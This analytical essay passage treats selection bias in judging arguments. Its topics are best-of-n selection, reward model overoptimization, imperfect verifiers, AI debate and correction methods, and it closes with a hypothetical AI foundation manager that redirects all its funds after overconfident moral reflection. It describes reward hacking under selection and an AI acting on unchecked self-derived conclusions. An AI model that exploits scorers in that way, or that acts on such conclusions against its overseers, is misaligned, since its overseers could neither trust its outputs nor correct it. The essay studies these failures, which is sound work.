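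Zakary Tormala, Richard Petty and Pablo Briñol extended this to persuasion in *Ease of Retrieval Effects in Persuasion* (2002). Their participants read a persuasive message and listed either a few or many thoughts in response. People who listed a few favourable thoughts were more persuaded than people who struggled to list many, because they had more confidence in their thoughts.

Such doubt can be reasonable, since difficulty finding good arguments suggests that there are few of them. But effort is a poor measure of how many arguments someone has considered. A quick thinker can come up with twenty without strain, so she gets no warning, even though she may overrate her favourite more than a slower thinker who found only five overrates his.

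The ease-of-retrieval effect replicates in part. Evan Weingarten and Wesley Hutchinson combined 263 studies in *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?* (2018) and found a medium-sized average effect. They estimated that publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results, might account for up to a third of it. The feeling of ease explained only a third to a half of the effect in standard experiments. A year later, David Yeager and colleagues reported tests of seven famous social psychology findings on representative samples of American adults. Six replicated; the exception was an ease-of-retrieval effect in which recalling more examples was supposed to reverse people's judgements. A modest effect probably exists under some conditions, but it is too unreliable to count on as protection against overrating a favourite argument.

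### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies varies how many arguments people think up and then measures how much they overrate the one they keep. Farina and colleagues varied the number of options, but another person chose among them. Schwarz and colleagues varied how many examples people produced, but had no independent measure of how assertive those people were. Trouche and colleagues knew which answers were right, but their participants gave only one argument for each.

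A researcher could combine these designs by asking people for either two or twenty arguments about questions with known answers. Participants would rate each argument and keep the best one. The researcher could then compare their confidence in that argument with how often the chosen arguments supported the right answer. Under the normal model, people should be more overconfident after giving twenty arguments than after giving two. The difficulty of finding the last few arguments might make people more cautious and reduce this difference, but existing experiments do not show by how much.

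## What happens when language models keep the best-rated answer

With language models, researchers can run something close to the experiment that is missing for people. In best-of-n selection, a program asks a model for n answers to one question, a scorer rates them, and the program keeps the highest-rated one. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) describes this method as perhaps the most widely used of its kind. The scorer is often a reward model, which developers train to predict which of two answers a person would prefer.

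An answer's rating corresponds to an argument's apparent force, and its real quality corresponds to the argument's true force. Researchers can choose how many answers, n, the model generates, and in mathematics or programming they can often check whether the selected answer is right.

### True quality rises, then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the classic measurement. Human ratings were too expensive, so a large reward model supplied the "true" scores. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements and used those to select answers. As n grew, the rating of the selected answer kept rising, but its true score rose and then fell. A simple formula fitted the true scores:

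true gain = d(α − βd), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

Here d measures how far selection moves the answers away from what the model would normally write. It grows slowly, from 1.2 for ten answers to 2.4 for 1,000 and 3.2 for 60,000. The constants α and β depend on the scorer. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using up to 1,000 answers, then tested it successfully up to 60,000.

True quality can fall slowly after its peak. If it peaks at n = 1,000, the formula implies that choosing from ten answers gives 74 percent of the peak gain and choosing from 60,000 still gives 91 percent. At 60,000, the rating is too high, but the chosen answer is still far better than an unselected one.

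In the normal model, the winner's true quality never falls. Gao and colleagues concluded that their scorers' errors must violate the normal model's assumptions, or that selection was also doing harm in some other way. Larger scorers and more training data raised the true scores. Using a larger model to write the answers produced better candidates but barely changed the gap between their rated and true quality.

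Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the exercise with a much larger model as the standard and up to 8,192 answers per question. They varied the scorer's training data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest true gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each tenfold increase in data added a little less than the last. In their theory, generating more answers stops helping once the number of answers per question passes a limit roughly proportional to the number of comparisons, because the scorer is not accurate enough to distinguish the best ones.

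Both studies used a model as the standard of true quality. They therefore measure how far a small scorer departs from a large one, and they cannot detect mistakes the two share.

### Large overstatements, good choices

Hu and Tang avoided this problem in their tests of self-rewritten instructions by checking answers against known labels. After many rounds of rewriting, instructions selected using 16 questions scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on those questions than on fresh ones. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

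They also examined GEPA, a program that improves instructions in a similar way. On a task of sorting questions by type, GEPA's reported improvement was 26.5 points too high with 16 scoring questions and 1.9 points too low with 256. But the real improvements were almost the same, at 18.5 and 19.0 points. Scoring an instruction on 16 questions takes less computation, so GEPA considered 91 instructions on the same budget instead of 9. The wider search seems to have made up for the less accurate scores.

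MIPROv2, another program of this kind, chooses from a largely fixed list of instructions, so scoring each one on fewer questions doesn't let it try more of them. On the same task, it gained 11.4 points when it scored instructions on 256 questions and only 5.8 when it used 16. Poor scoring therefore did affect the choice when the number of candidates stayed the same.

Choosing the top-rated answer can also do no harm but still miss most of the possible gain. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, used an August 2025 version of GPT-5 to rate four answers to each of 5,000 questions. Choosing the top-rated answer achieved 21 percent of the improvement possible with perfect choices. It picked the best answer 32 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

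Its ratings had looked much better than that because they had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores across all questions and answers. Among answers to the same question, the correlation was only 0.27. Much of the agreement came from recognizing which questions generally had good answers, which doesn't help to choose between answers to one question. The judge also gave equal ratings in two thirds of the comparisons. When Landesberg instead asked it to compare two answers directly, it achieved 61 percent of the possible gain, up from 21 percent on the same pairs, though some pairs were very easy, so 61 percent overstates how well it chooses. Much of the problem was the coarse rating scale rather than an inability to tell the answers apart.

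### How often a larger n makes the choice worse

On public test data, keeping the best-rated answer leads to worse results less often than Gao and colleagues' curve might suggest. Gui and colleagues examined 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers to each question. The answers in the top eighth of ratings were right less often than the average answer in only 6 of the 65 combinations of model and task, all involving programming. One reward model was most accurate when choosing between two answers, and was 5.9 percentage points less accurate when choosing among 32. Three others did worse than a random choice with just two answers, and were 8 to 17 points worse than random with 32.

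*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the rise and fall inevitable for a broad class of selection methods. That seems too strong as a practical forecast, because most of Gui and colleagues' combinations showed no fall, though one could still begin beyond the 32 answers they tested. Other experiments do find problems as n grows. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), accuracy on school mathematics problems rose and then fell. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which concerns models that control robots, selection increasingly favoured actions with over-optimistic scores.

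In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) offer an explanation that doesn't require heavy tails. They scored 10,000 answers to each problem in a large collection. Right answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. When they do, a right answer tends to score highest among a few answers because of the higher average, but a wrong one tends to score highest among many because of the wider spread, just as the columnist's exotic claims beat her familiar ones.

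If both sets of scores follow bell curves, the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at about

n* = exp[(difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)]

The result is extremely sensitive to the spread of wrong answers' scores. Suppose right answers score one unit higher on average, with a standard deviation of 1. Wrong answers catch up at around 270,000 answers if their standard deviation is 1.2, but at around 23 if it is 1.4. This may explain why a fall appears early in some experiments and not at all in others, even when the scorers look about equally good on average.

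### Checkers that pass wrong answers

Some scorers only pass or fail an answer, as when a programmer repeatedly asks a model for code until some passes a set of tests. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied what happens when the tests are incomplete. They found that some code that passed the usual tests for a set of programming problems failed a much longer set of tests. More attempts raise the chance that some answer passes, but not the chance that a passing answer is right, so accuracy has a ceiling however many attempts are made.

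Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula. Let p be the chance that one attempt is right, t the share of right answers that pass and f the share of wrong answers that pass. An attempt is then both right and passing with probability a = tp, and it passes at all with probability s = tp + f(1 − p). If the program submits the first answer that passes,

chance of submitting a right answer = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ)

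The second factor approaches 1 as n grows, so the first factor, which does not depend on n, is the ceiling. The table compares an easier problem, which the model solves in 20 percent of attempts, with a harder one, which it solves in 1 percent. The checker passes 90 percent of right answers and 10 percent of wrong ones.

| Attempts allowed | Easier: right answer submitted | Easier: wrong answer submitted | Harder: right answer submitted | Harder: wrong answer submitted |
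|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 8% | 1% | 10% |
| 5 | 54% | 24% | 4% | 40% |
| 20 | 69% | 31% | 7% | 82% |
| 100 | 69% | 31% | 8% | 92% |

More attempts never lower the chance of submitting a right answer, but on the harder problems they mostly replace "no answer" with a wrong one. It makes sense to keep trying if wrong answers do no harm. Otherwise it can be better to stop early, because easier problems tend to produce a passing answer first and later passes come increasingly from the harder ones. For example, if three quarters of the problems are easier ones, and a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the best limit is seven attempts. Stroebl and colleagues found that the best number of attempts was often below ten on real programming problems, and could be zero when mistakes were very harmful.

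The same thing can happen when developers train models on answers that passed a check. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) points out that sampling heavily on very hard problems gives wrong answers more chances to pass and end up in the training data. *NOVA* (2026) describes a similar problem in AI systems that collect discoveries. As new valid results become rarer, a checker with a fixed error rate can let in more invalid results than valid ones.

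A proof checker accepts only valid proofs, so f = 0 and there is no such ceiling. Every answer that passes is right, and a larger n can only help, but most arguments have no such checker.

### Better writers make subtler mistakes

Stroebl and colleagues found that code that passed the tests was more likely to be wrong if it came from a weaker model. Iyengar found that wrong code was more likely to pass if it came from a stronger model. On one set of programming problems, 1.5 percent of wrong answers from Vicuna-7B, a small early model, passed the tests, compared with 31 percent from GPT-4o, a much stronger model.

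The two findings are compatible because one is a share of passing answers and the other is a share of wrong answers. If the weak model is right 10 percent of the time and the strong one 90 percent, and all right answers pass, about 12 percent of the weak model's passing answers are wrong, compared with 3 percent of the strong model's. A passing answer from the strong model therefore deserves more trust, even though that model's wrong answers are more likely to pass.

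Language models that check answers have the same difficulty. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models both as writers and as checkers, and found that checkers had more trouble spotting the mistakes of stronger writers. Stronger checkers usually did better, but when the writer was strong, or the problems were very easy or very hard, GPT-4o sometimes had little advantage over a much smaller model.

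Asking several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar looked at 11,015 wrong answers to competition mathematics problems and found that a third had convinced at least six of eight model judges. Taking the majority of nine judgements instead of one didn't help there, because it raised the acceptance of wrong answers slightly more than of right ones. On graduate-level science questions, where the judges disagreed more about wrong answers, majority voting improved accuracy by as much as 4.8 percentage points.

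These were short problems with known answers, and there is less evidence for longer arguments. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), an account of research in economic theory with AI agents, warns that an error will go unnoticed if the agent proposing a result and the agent checking it both accept the same flawed step. *CARE* (2026) cites earlier evidence that model judges overrate answers from their own family of models. If one model writes and judges all n answers, this bias may act as an error shared by every answer and hardly affect which one wins.

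A judge that prefers long answers gives them higher ratings, so keeping the best-rated answer favours padding. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) compared 15 model judges and found that this preference was strong in cheap models and absent in the most capable ones.

### Persuasion with and without an opponent

Optimizing for persuasiveness directly targets how strong an argument seems. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 participants, in which 19 language models argued about 707 political issues. Extra training made models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and changes to their instructions up to 27 percent. The researchers also checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims and found that where these methods increased persuasiveness, they also lowered accuracy.

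We would expect this from a = v + e if people miss some false claims. But it is not a direct measurement of overstatement, because an argument with a false claim can still have a true conclusion, and many political questions have no agreed answer to check against.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) found an apparently opposite result. Two models read a story and defended different answers to a question about it, and a judge who could not read the story chose between them. Model judges were right 76 percent of the time and human judges 88 percent, compared with 48 and 60 percent without a debate. When Khan and colleagues made both debaters more persuasive, partly by having each keep the most persuasive of several arguments, the judges became more accurate.

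The most important difference is probably that Khan's debaters each faced an opponent who searched equally hard. The normal model shows how this can help. Let true force and judging error each have a standard deviation of 1, and let arguments for the right answer be one unit stronger on average. Each side presents its most convincing argument, and the judge picks the side whose argument seems stronger.

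| Arguments considered for the right answer | Arguments considered for the wrong answer | Judge picks the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69% |
| 10 | 10 | 81% |
| 100 | 100 | 89% |
| 1 | 10 | 24% |

When both sides search equally, they overstate their cases by the same amount on average, so the overstatements tend to cancel. Di Tillio and colleagues showed that selection makes arguments more informative when the noise follows a bell curve, so the judge also does better than with two random arguments. If only the wrong side searches, its best argument usually wins. People in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments could object, but they had no equally prepared opponent to object on their behalf.

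The results in the table depend on apparent force following a bell curve. If it had an exponential upper tail instead, equal searches would make the judge less accurate. In Khan's debates, the text contained the answer, and judges could see which quotations were genuine. Debates about politics or morality often lack both advantages, so the result may not apply to them.

Debate also needs arguments for true claims to be stronger on average. A model that can persuade people both for and against the same claim could still succeed more often when it argues for the truth. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on persuasion by language models, considers the objection that such a model's persuasiveness can't depend on whether the claim is true, but this goes too far.

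*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) compared how persuasive models and people were when they argued for true and for false answers, and found that arguing for the truth gave models a smaller advantage than it gave people. This is possibly because the models were more persuasive overall, in which case the advantage may shrink further as models improve. If it were half as large as in the table, a judge hearing the best of ten arguments from each side would be right 67 percent of the time instead of 81 percent.

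## Ways of correcting for the selection, and what they cost

A debate judge has some protection because an opponent searches as hard as the advocate. A columnist who picks one claim out of a hundred has no opponent, so she has to correct her own ratings or find someone to check them. Every remedy either needs information she may lack or discounts some sound arguments.

### Shrinking the ratings

Smith and Winkler treat an estimate as a noisy measurement and combine it with what they expected before they made it. The columnist expects a typical argument to have no force, so her corrected rating for an argument with apparent force a is

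a·σv²/(σv² + σe²)

If she judges all her arguments equally well, shrinking multiplies every rating by the same fraction, so she chooses the same claim as before and reports less confidence in it. The order can change if she judges some kinds of argument better than others. Her best-looking exotic argument drops from 7.9 to 0.8, below the best-looking familiar one at 2.2. She has to shrink the ratings before she chooses, because shrinking them afterwards would only correct her confidence in the worse claim.

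In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal ran the same kind of simulation for 30 charities, half with solid evidence and half speculative. True effects varied equally in both groups, but the estimates for the speculative charities had errors four times as large. A speculative charity had the highest raw estimate 93 percent of the time. Comparing the front-runners of the two groups by raw estimate identified the better one only about 30 percent of the time. After the estimates were shrunk, the comparison was right 75 percent of the time.

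Picking the highest shrunken rating does not bring back the optimizer's curse, provided the shrinkage fractions are right. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* suspected that it would, since shrinkage produces new estimates and the reader again picks the highest. A raw rating is correct on average over all the ratings that one argument might have received, while a shrunken rating is correct on average over all the arguments that receive the same raw rating. The columnist knows the ratings when she chooses, so the shrunken rating stays correct on average for whichever argument she picks.

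If she has guessed the fractions, though, her mistakes also affect the choice, and she will tend to pick an argument from a group she trusted too much.

### The problem of the prior

Another commenter on the same post couldn't see what prior to use, and suggested a cruder rule of distrusting an argument more when its chain of reasoning is longer. The difficulty of choosing a prior is the most serious objection to shrinkage. The columnist's ratings of exotic arguments have a variance of 10, which is the sum of the variances of true force and error, but she doesn't know how much comes from each. If true force contributes 1 and error 9, she should keep a tenth of each rating, which gives the best-looking exotic argument 0.8. If true force contributes 9 and error 1, she should keep nine tenths, which gives the same argument 7.1.

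A company that has run thousands of online experiments can estimate the division from its records. Chris Smith, a former analyst at the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) that people comparing charitable causes rarely have such records. Nobody has rigorously measured what most programs achieve, and many causes are too new to have a history. Smith borrows the term "wrong-way reduction" from the writer David Chapman to describe a hard problem's simple solution that turns out to need something people don't have.

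People can still make up a prior, but Chris Smith doubts that the numbers mean much. He expects that one atheist might put the probability of an all-powerful god at 10 percent, another at 1 percent and another at 0.001 percent. All are low, but the highest is 10,000 times the lowest, so a calculation could give wildly different results depending on which one it used. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, had proposed relying on intuition for the prior. Smith agrees that people should take intuitions seriously, but thinks calling this a Bayesian adjustment makes ordinary critical thinking sound like a mathematical method.

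The difficulty is worse for philosophical arguments, because no later result will show how strong an argument about free will, for example, really was. A donor, by contrast, may eventually find out how many children a vaccine saved.

Still, a reader who refuses to shrink her ratings is multiplying them by 1, which is right only if she never misjudges an argument. And she may not need an exact fraction to choose between two arguments. The familiar argument deserves 2.2, so the exotic one wins only if she should keep more than 28 percent of its rating of 7.9. If she thinks the right figure is between 5 and 20 percent, she can choose the familiar claim without settling on a number. If she thinks it might be anywhere from 5 to 90 percent, her choice depends on a guess.

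Correcting for the optimizer's curse can also shrink an estimate twice for the same reason. GiveWell already multiplies the main result for deworming, which rests largely on a single experiment, by 0.13. titotal thinks it would be a mistake to add a full correction for the curse, because this discount already allows for a lucky trial, which is one of the things that make an option likely to be chosen. GiveWell says its scrutiny of the leading charities already reduces the problem. titotal is not fully persuaded, since GiveWell seems to adjust each charity separately and ignore how it came to choose them.

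### A reader who took no part in choosing

A second reader can remove the bias without any prior. Suppose the columnist picks the best-looking of 100 arguments, and her errors and the arguments' true force both have a standard deviation of 1. Her rating for the winner averages 3.55, while its true force averages 1.77. A colleague whose errors are just as large but independent of hers then rates the same argument. The colleague's errors had no influence on which argument won, so they still average zero, and the new rating averages 1.77. The columnist should report the colleague's rating alone.

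Comparing readers also helps with the missing prior. If two equally reliable people rate a batch of exotic arguments and make independent errors, the correlation between their ratings is the fraction of each rating's distance from the average that they should keep. A correlation of 0.1 means keeping a tenth of that distance. Errors the readers share make the correlation too high, so it is best to treat it as an upper limit.

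The colleague should not know that the argument won or what rating it got. The columnist is a poor substitute, since people go easy on their own arguments and often repeat their mistakes on a second reading. She must also accept the colleague's rating. If she sends her top three arguments and keeps the one her colleague likes best, she is selecting on the colleague's errors, and the colleague's rating of the winner will be too high by about 0.7.

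Errors that both readers make are harder to deal with. Both may misjudge one particular argument, perhaps because neither has heard the best reply to it. This differs from the error discussed earlier, which raised every argument on the list equally and so did not affect which one won. Kempe's flawed proof, for example, had new readers for a decade before the mistake was found. If half of the variance in the two readers' errors is common to both, the colleague will overrate the winner by 0.89. She will report about 93 percent when she should report 85 percent, and their agreement will look like confirmation.

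*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows how easily researchers mistake an evaluation based on a model's predictions for an independent check. In one example, an algorithm assigns refugees to cities. A statistical model predicts each person's chance of finding work in each city, and the algorithm chooses the assignment with the highest predicted employment. The researchers then use predictions to report how much employment would rise. The paper found that 53 of 55 papers on data-driven decisions published in *Management Science* over a decade evaluated their results with a predictive model in this way.

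Some researchers split their data and train one model to choose and another to evaluate, which is like bringing in a second reader. Bastani and colleagues show that this removes the bias only if the evaluating model's predictions are unbiased. Both models may be biased because they use the same oversimplified formula, or because they pull their predictions towards zero where data are scarce, as many modern methods do to avoid fitting noise. Two philosophers with the same training could make similar mistakes, such as giving no weight to objections from a field that neither has studied.

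To measure the bias, Bastani and colleagues simulated refugees for whom no assignment could do better than a random one. The usual method still estimated that employment would rise by around 60 percent. Published studies of real refugees had reported gains of 22 to 75 percent. The simulation doesn't show that the real gains were imaginary, and one of the teams has since used a sounder method to establish that its matching helps. In a randomized trial, researchers can avoid predictions by looking at the people who happened to get the assignment that the algorithm would have chosen. The equivalent for an argument is to test a prediction that follows from it, instead of asking another person how convincing it sounds, but many moral and philosophical arguments have no testable implications.

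### A better choice or a better estimate

A colleague who only checks the winning argument can't help choose it, so the winner is worse on average. If the columnist and her colleague average their ratings of all 100 arguments and take the highest, the winner is worth 2.05 on average, but they overrate it by 1.02. If the columnist chooses alone and her colleague rates only the winner, it is worth 1.77 and the colleague's rating is unbiased. Using both readers to choose is better for someone who mainly wants the best argument, but someone who needs to know how much to believe it may prefer to hold one back.

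*Valuing Winners* reaches a similar conclusion about randomized experiments. In its simulations, the uncorrected averages were best for picking a treatment because they used all the data. When the treatments were similar, cross-fitting gave the best estimate of how well the chosen treatment would do. This method uses one part of the data to choose a treatment and another to evaluate it, then repeats the process with the roles switched. When one treatment was far better than the other, the uncorrected estimate was best because there was little selection bias to remove.

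Corrections also tend to make an estimate less stable. A corrected estimate may be too imprecise for a company to tell whether a new web page beats the current one. The colleague's rating is also imprecise. It is right on average but typically off by 1 in any one case, whereas the columnist's own rating would typically be off by only 0.7 after shrinkage with the right fraction.

### Searching equally hard for rebuttals

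Looking for rebuttals can reduce the error in judging arguments, whereas shrinkage only adjusts for the error's average size. One commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* advised trying hardest to refute the options that look best, then penalizing any uncertainty that remains. This is sensible because a flaw in an argument ranked fortieth rarely affects the choice.

But if the columnist thoroughly checks only the winner, its rating will usually fall below 3.04, the average rating of the runner-up among her 100 arguments. She may then switch to the runner-up, whose flaws she hasn't looked for. The runner-up's true force averages only 1.52, so she would probably be trading a better argument for a worse one. She needs to check the runner-up just as thoroughly before comparing the two, and keep checking whichever argument is rated highest until that is one she has already checked.

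When all the arguments concern one claim, she should also look for arguments on the other side, and courts rely on something like this. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* Yudkowsky writes that two clever people arguing for opposite sides are almost as good as one curious inquirer if the question is which of two boxes contains a diamond. Many real questions have more than two sides, and a debate between two of them may never bring up the right answer. Even so, Yudkowsky thinks people can't really trust the theory of natural selection until they have listened to creationists for five minutes.

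With rival claims, an equal search means making the best case for each. Carl Shulman, a researcher commenting on an essay by Karnofsky about comparing charities, suspected that one cause often looks vastly better than the others because people have explored the largest possible gains only for that cause. For example, they might count its effects on future generations but leave out those of its rivals. He expected the enormous gaps to shrink if people made the most ambitious case for every cause. Karnofsky agreed to some extent, but replied that such cases rely on very uncertain guesses, and that those guesses could still outweigh everything else.

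One correction is to search as hard for arguments against a claim as for arguments in its favor, and then stop. This is difficult for one person because it takes about twice the time, and people tend to look harder for reasons to keep a view than for reasons to drop it. Rebuttals are arguments too, so someone who thinks of twenty and keeps the most damaging will probably overrate it. An endless search for rebuttals could therefore lead them to reject a sound argument.

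### A limit on any single argument

Another remedy is to decide in advance to limit how far any single argument can move a belief. The best-known defence of this idea is Karnofsky's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), the essay on which Shulman was commenting. In sequence thinking, a person combines every consideration in one chain of reasoning and accepts the conclusion. In cluster thinking, they consider a decision from several perspectives and limit the influence of the uncertain ones. A shaky argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising a cause as global poverty then counts no more than a shaky argument that it is 10 times as promising.

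One reason for the limit is that a chain of propositions fails if any one of them is false. Karnofsky cites Robin Hanson's case for cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of reviving them later, which relies on ten propositions that Hanson thinks are each 50 to 80 percent probable. If each has a probability of 70 percent, the probability that all ten are true is about 3 percent. If the correct probability for one of them is 1 in 100,000, that falls to 4 in ten million.

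Another reason is that people estimate their corrections with the same judgement that made the mistake. Karnofsky imagines a drunk person who reasons that jumping from a height would be an excellent idea. He knows his reasoning is unreliable, but he would have to use it to work out how much to discount the conclusion. A fixed limit has an advantage over shrinkage here because it protects him without any calculation.

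The normal model doesn't support a limit, because in that model an argument's true force rises in proportion to its rating. This changes if the columnist occasionally makes large errors. Suppose the columnist's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 in 19 judgements out of 20 and 5 in the remaining one, while true force still has a standard deviation of 1.

| Apparent force | After keeping 80 percent | With a limit of 1.8 | True force on average |
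|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 1.8 | 0.2 |

Ordinary shrinkage leaves the highest ratings far too high, because they nearly always come from blunders. The limit does better, though it still leaves the highest ratings too high. At any rating she is likely to give, arguments are worth at most about 1.8 on average, so in this model she loses nothing on average by setting the limit there.

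The limit makes her update too little in the rare case where a very strong argument is sound. Suppose a claim starts at 1 in 1,000, and a sound argument should multiply its odds by 1,000, raising her credence to one half. With a limit of 1.8, her credence rises only to 0.6 percent, and she would need about four independent arguments of that strength to reach one half.

Robert Wiblin raised a similar worry in a comment on Karnofsky's essay. Suppose a charity that promotes space colonization already has the maximum score for potential impact, and astronomers then discover that the universe is 10²² times larger than anyone thought. That score can't rise, so the decision stays the same. Wiblin conjectured that cluster thinking fails less often than sequence thinking, but fails in the cases that matter most. Karnofsky disagreed, and thought that even an ideal reasoner might not react to the discovery.

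A limit on the weight of each argument also depends on how people count arguments. An advocate can split one argument into five and get five times the allowed weight. Helen Toner, another commenter, pointed out that weighing many perspectives can look a lot like rationalization, where a person who loses one argument produces the next. Karnofsky admitted that he often mistakes one for the other.

Using the same limit for both kinds of claim wouldn't help the columnist with her familiar and exotic claims, because the best argument of each kind would count for 1.8. She has to set a lower limit for the kind she judges badly, as Karnofsky does for uncertain perspectives, so she still needs some idea of how reliable her judgment is.

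Karnofsky thinks the world needs more sequence thinking, because it produces original ideas and makes assumptions easy to criticize. He uses it to explore a question and cluster thinking to make the final choice. This makes the limit less of a drawback, since a startling argument can still lead to further investigation before anyone acts on it.

### Arguments one cannot refute

Scott Alexander goes further in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay on Slate Star Codex, and ignores unorthodox arguments about ancient history, however good they sound. As a young man he read Immanuel Velikovsky's unorthodox history of the ancient world and found it obviously correct. The rebuttals then seemed just as obviously correct, as did the replies to them, and so on for several rounds. If false arguments in some field sound as convincing to him as true ones, a convincing argument has a likelihood ratio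 of 1 and he should keep his earlier view.

Alexander had some evidence that his judgement was this bad. He had read several other unorthodox authors, whose theories contradicted each other, and every theory had seemed practically proven. If ten incompatible theories all convince a reader, at least nine of those judgements are mistaken. Anyone can use this test to estimate roughly how far to trust a convincing argument in that field, even when nobody knows which theory is right.

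In *The Limitations of the Open Mind*, Jeremy Fantl defends ignoring some arguments. He calls an argument "apparently flawless" if a person has spent time on it, finds every step compelling and can't say where it goes wrong. Zeno's arguments that nothing moves are apparently flawless to most people, who still know that things move. Fantl thinks the same can be true of arguments on controversial questions. Clever people work hard on arguments for both sides, often with methods that outsiders can't assess, so an outsider should expect to meet apparently flawless arguments against things she knows. Meeting one is therefore only weak evidence that she is wrong.

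Suppose a man is 95 percent sure of a claim outside his own field. He thinks that if he is wrong, he has a 90 percent chance of meeting an argument against the claim that he can't fault, and that if he is right, the chance is 60 percent. Meeting one should lower his confidence only to 93 percent. An expert who would be fooled only 5 percent of the time when right should fall from 95 to 51 percent. Fantl accepts the odd result that knowing less about a subject can make it easier to keep one's knowledge after meeting a counterargument.

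The number of arguments searched also matters. Suppose 3 percent of arguments against a belief seem flawless to this man if the belief is false, and 1 percent if it is true. A randomly chosen argument that seems flawless to him is then evidence of 3 to 1 that the belief is false. If his opponents searched 500 arguments to find one that seems flawless, the ratio is only about 1.01 to 1, because they would almost certainly have found one either way.

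An old puzzle raises a problem for this position. If I know that Tom stole the book, I know that any evidence of his innocence is misleading, so it seems I may ignore it. The usual reply is that new evidence can destroy my knowledge, and then I no longer know that the evidence is misleading. Fantl agrees that surprising evidence can do this, but argues that evidence I should have expected often can't.

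Fantl's permission to dismiss a counterargument applies to people who know something, but people who only think they know it will grant themselves the same permission. As a partial safeguard, Fantl says the belief should rest on evidence that the person can assess well, and the counterargument on methods that she can't. Someone who can assess both equally well doesn't meet this condition.

Alexander acknowledges that people who always follow arguments where they lead, though more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, are also the only ones who can discover that something everyone takes for granted is wrong. Deferring to respectable opinion is also dangerous. A law student commenting on the essay had studied the American laws that allowed compulsory sterilization, and found that nearly everyone involved had very convincing arguments for them. When the Supreme Court upheld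 such a law in 1927, only one justice dissented. Trusting eminent judges would have meant accepting a policy that someone who distrusted all clever arguments might have rejected.

### When selection becomes an excuse

Anyone can object to an unwelcome argument by saying that somebody picked it because it sounded good. This is nearly always true, but it applies equally to the arguments on the other side. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* Yudkowsky calls this a "Fully General Counterargument", meaning one that works equally well against any conclusion.

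Applying the correction unevenly can make someone confident even when the arguments are balanced. Suppose a woman hears one argument for a claim and one against it, each the best from an equally wide search, and rates both at 3. If she halves both ratings, they cancel and she stays at even odds. If she halves only the unwelcome argument's rating, she ends up 82 percent sure of the view she prefers, though every step may feel like healthy skepticism. She can guard against this by setting the discount before she knows which side an argument supports, or by asking what she would do if the same search had produced the opposite conclusion.

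The size of the discount also has to be justified. In *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, titotal (2026) applied a model of the optimizer's curse to estimates of threats to human survival. A commenter in a discussion titled *Given the optimizer’s cause, how do I optimally pick a cause area?* objected that the model assumes from the start that almost no threats are highly probable, and that nobody in it updates on evidence. The commenter accepted that estimates for speculative, unresearched threats may well be inflated, but not that the model could settle the matter for a cause such as AI safety. If the objection describes the model correctly, much of the discount comes from the prior, and someone who expects dangerous threats to be more common could accept the optimizer's curse and still apply a much smaller discount.

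## Whether a more capable AI would be misled by its own reflection

An AI system could consider millions of moral arguments, far more than a columnist or donor has time for, and then act on its conclusion. Suppose an AI manages a large charitable foundation, and its developers have encouraged it to improve its moral views. It starts by funding malaria treatment. After long reflection, it becomes almost certain that it should spend everything on reducing the number of wild insects, because it thinks their lives contain more pain than pleasure. This could be moral progress, or the AI could have missed a flaw in the argument.

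The case for expecting a mistake has four premises:

1. A more capable reasoner considers more arguments.
2. Its judgement of moral arguments does not improve as fast as its search widens.
3. It adopts the conclusion whose argument it finds most convincing.
4. Its values and actions follow its conclusions.

If all four conditions hold, the AI will become more overconfident as it becomes more capable. Its values won't necessarily get worse, because a wider search leads to a worse choice only if further conditions hold, such as heavy-tailed errors or very uneven judgement.

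### How widely a capable mind searches

Computers make wide searches easy. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, with the company's AI, Claude. They produced more than 250,000 pages, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

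Greater skill can also narrow a search. Strong chess players often consider only a few moves, because the bad ones don't occur to them. An AI that was good at moral philosophy might similarly think of five promising arguments without searching through a million poor ones.

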